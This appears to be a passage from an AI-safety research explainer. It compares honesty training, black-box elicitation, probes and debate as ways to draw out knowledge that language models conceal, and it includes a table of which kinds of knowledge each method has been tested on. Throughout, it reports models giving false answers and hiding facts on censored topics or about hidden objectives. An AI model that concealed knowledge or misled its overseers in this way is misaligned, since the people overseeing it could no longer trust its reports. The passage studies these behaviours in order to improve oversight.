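Honesty training worked especially well on the smaller model, where it revealed far more facts than any other method. But training on ordinary chat data and filling the prompt with random chat exchanges also increased truthfulness. The researchers suspect that some of the best methods disrupt a model's ability to conceal things but do little to make it more inclined to be honest. Disrupting concealment is enough when the model has a true answer ready, but not for a human simulator, which has no such answer ready.

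The researchers also tried two black-box methods on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The models initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, and both methods, continuing a document and adding truthful examples to the prompt, worked well. The models were too large for the team to try methods that need access to the weights, so the study provides no evidence about probes or honesty training at that scale. No method eliminated false answers in any of the models.

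Detecting the false answers was easier than preventing them. When the researchers showed a Qwen model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. The researchers also trained probes on pairs of examples in which the model makes the same statement, but the user has asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probes did nearly as well as the Qwen model's own judgments on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

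An overseer would probably get somewhat worse results from the probes. The researchers chose the layer and the training instructions by testing them on labelled answers, including answers to the ten tuning questions. They also left ambiguous answers out of the final test. Still, the probes were never trained on censored topics, so these results are better evidence of transfer than success on a planted secret.

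### What neither comparison tests

When no text is hidden from the judge, the judge still chooses between plain-language statements or checks a program or puzzle that has a definite solution. In experiments without planted secrets, the model still conceals historical facts that anyone could write down. Both comparisons change how the knowledge gap arises, but the answer remains in a form that people can already read.

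The missing case is implicit knowledge, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses as inferences without succinct justification. The paper says oversight methods should take such inferences into account even when nobody can state the reasons for them, but notes that most of the methods rely on an AI producing explanations or arguments.

The next table covers answers a model states freely and the four kinds of knowledge it may fail to state. "Tested" means researchers have scored a method on that kind of knowledge, whether or not the method worked.

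| Type of result | Freely stated answers | Withheld knowledge | Recall failures | Many weak cues | Concepts people lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate gains | Tested: large gains with hidden stories, mixed results without them | Untested: nobody trained the debaters to conceal a fact | Untested: nobody chose facts that the debaters had trouble recalling | Partly tested: some story questions depend on scattered hints | Untested: every answer was in human terms |
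| Black-box elicitation | Tested: people questioned an assistant about a story | Tested: trained secrets and censored topics | Tested: reasoning first recovered many facts | Partly tested: models named authors and learned patterns, but their explanations were unreliable or untested | Untested: researchers had no phrase to ask for or score |
| Probes and similar tools | Tested: film reviews and school mathematics | Tested: quirky models and censored answers | Tested: a probe ranked right answers that the model never wrote | Partly tested: one tool showed an unstated guess about a user's language | Partly tested: chess players learned from AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody used them to answer a question |
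| Trained honesty | Tested: models learned to correct users' sums | Tested: hidden objectives and censored topics | Partly tested: rewarding right answers improved recall, but only on checkable facts | Partly tested: models reported decision weights that researchers had set | Untested: nobody had honest answers to train on |

Researchers could test debate on weak cues fairly easily by using authorship. Two copies of a model would argue over which of two writers produced an unpublished passage, and the judge would see the passage and samples of both writers' work. All the samples should be on the same subject so the topic doesn't give the answer away. No text is hidden from the judge, the writer's identity is the answer key, and the evidence is spread over hundreds of small word choices.

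The researchers would first measure how often the model and the judge, each working alone, name the right writer. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge 55%. If the judge is still near 55% after the debates, the model has knowledge that its arguments failed to convey. If the judge reaches 80%, the debaters must have put much of that knowledge into words, or at least pointed the judge to the sentences where it shows.
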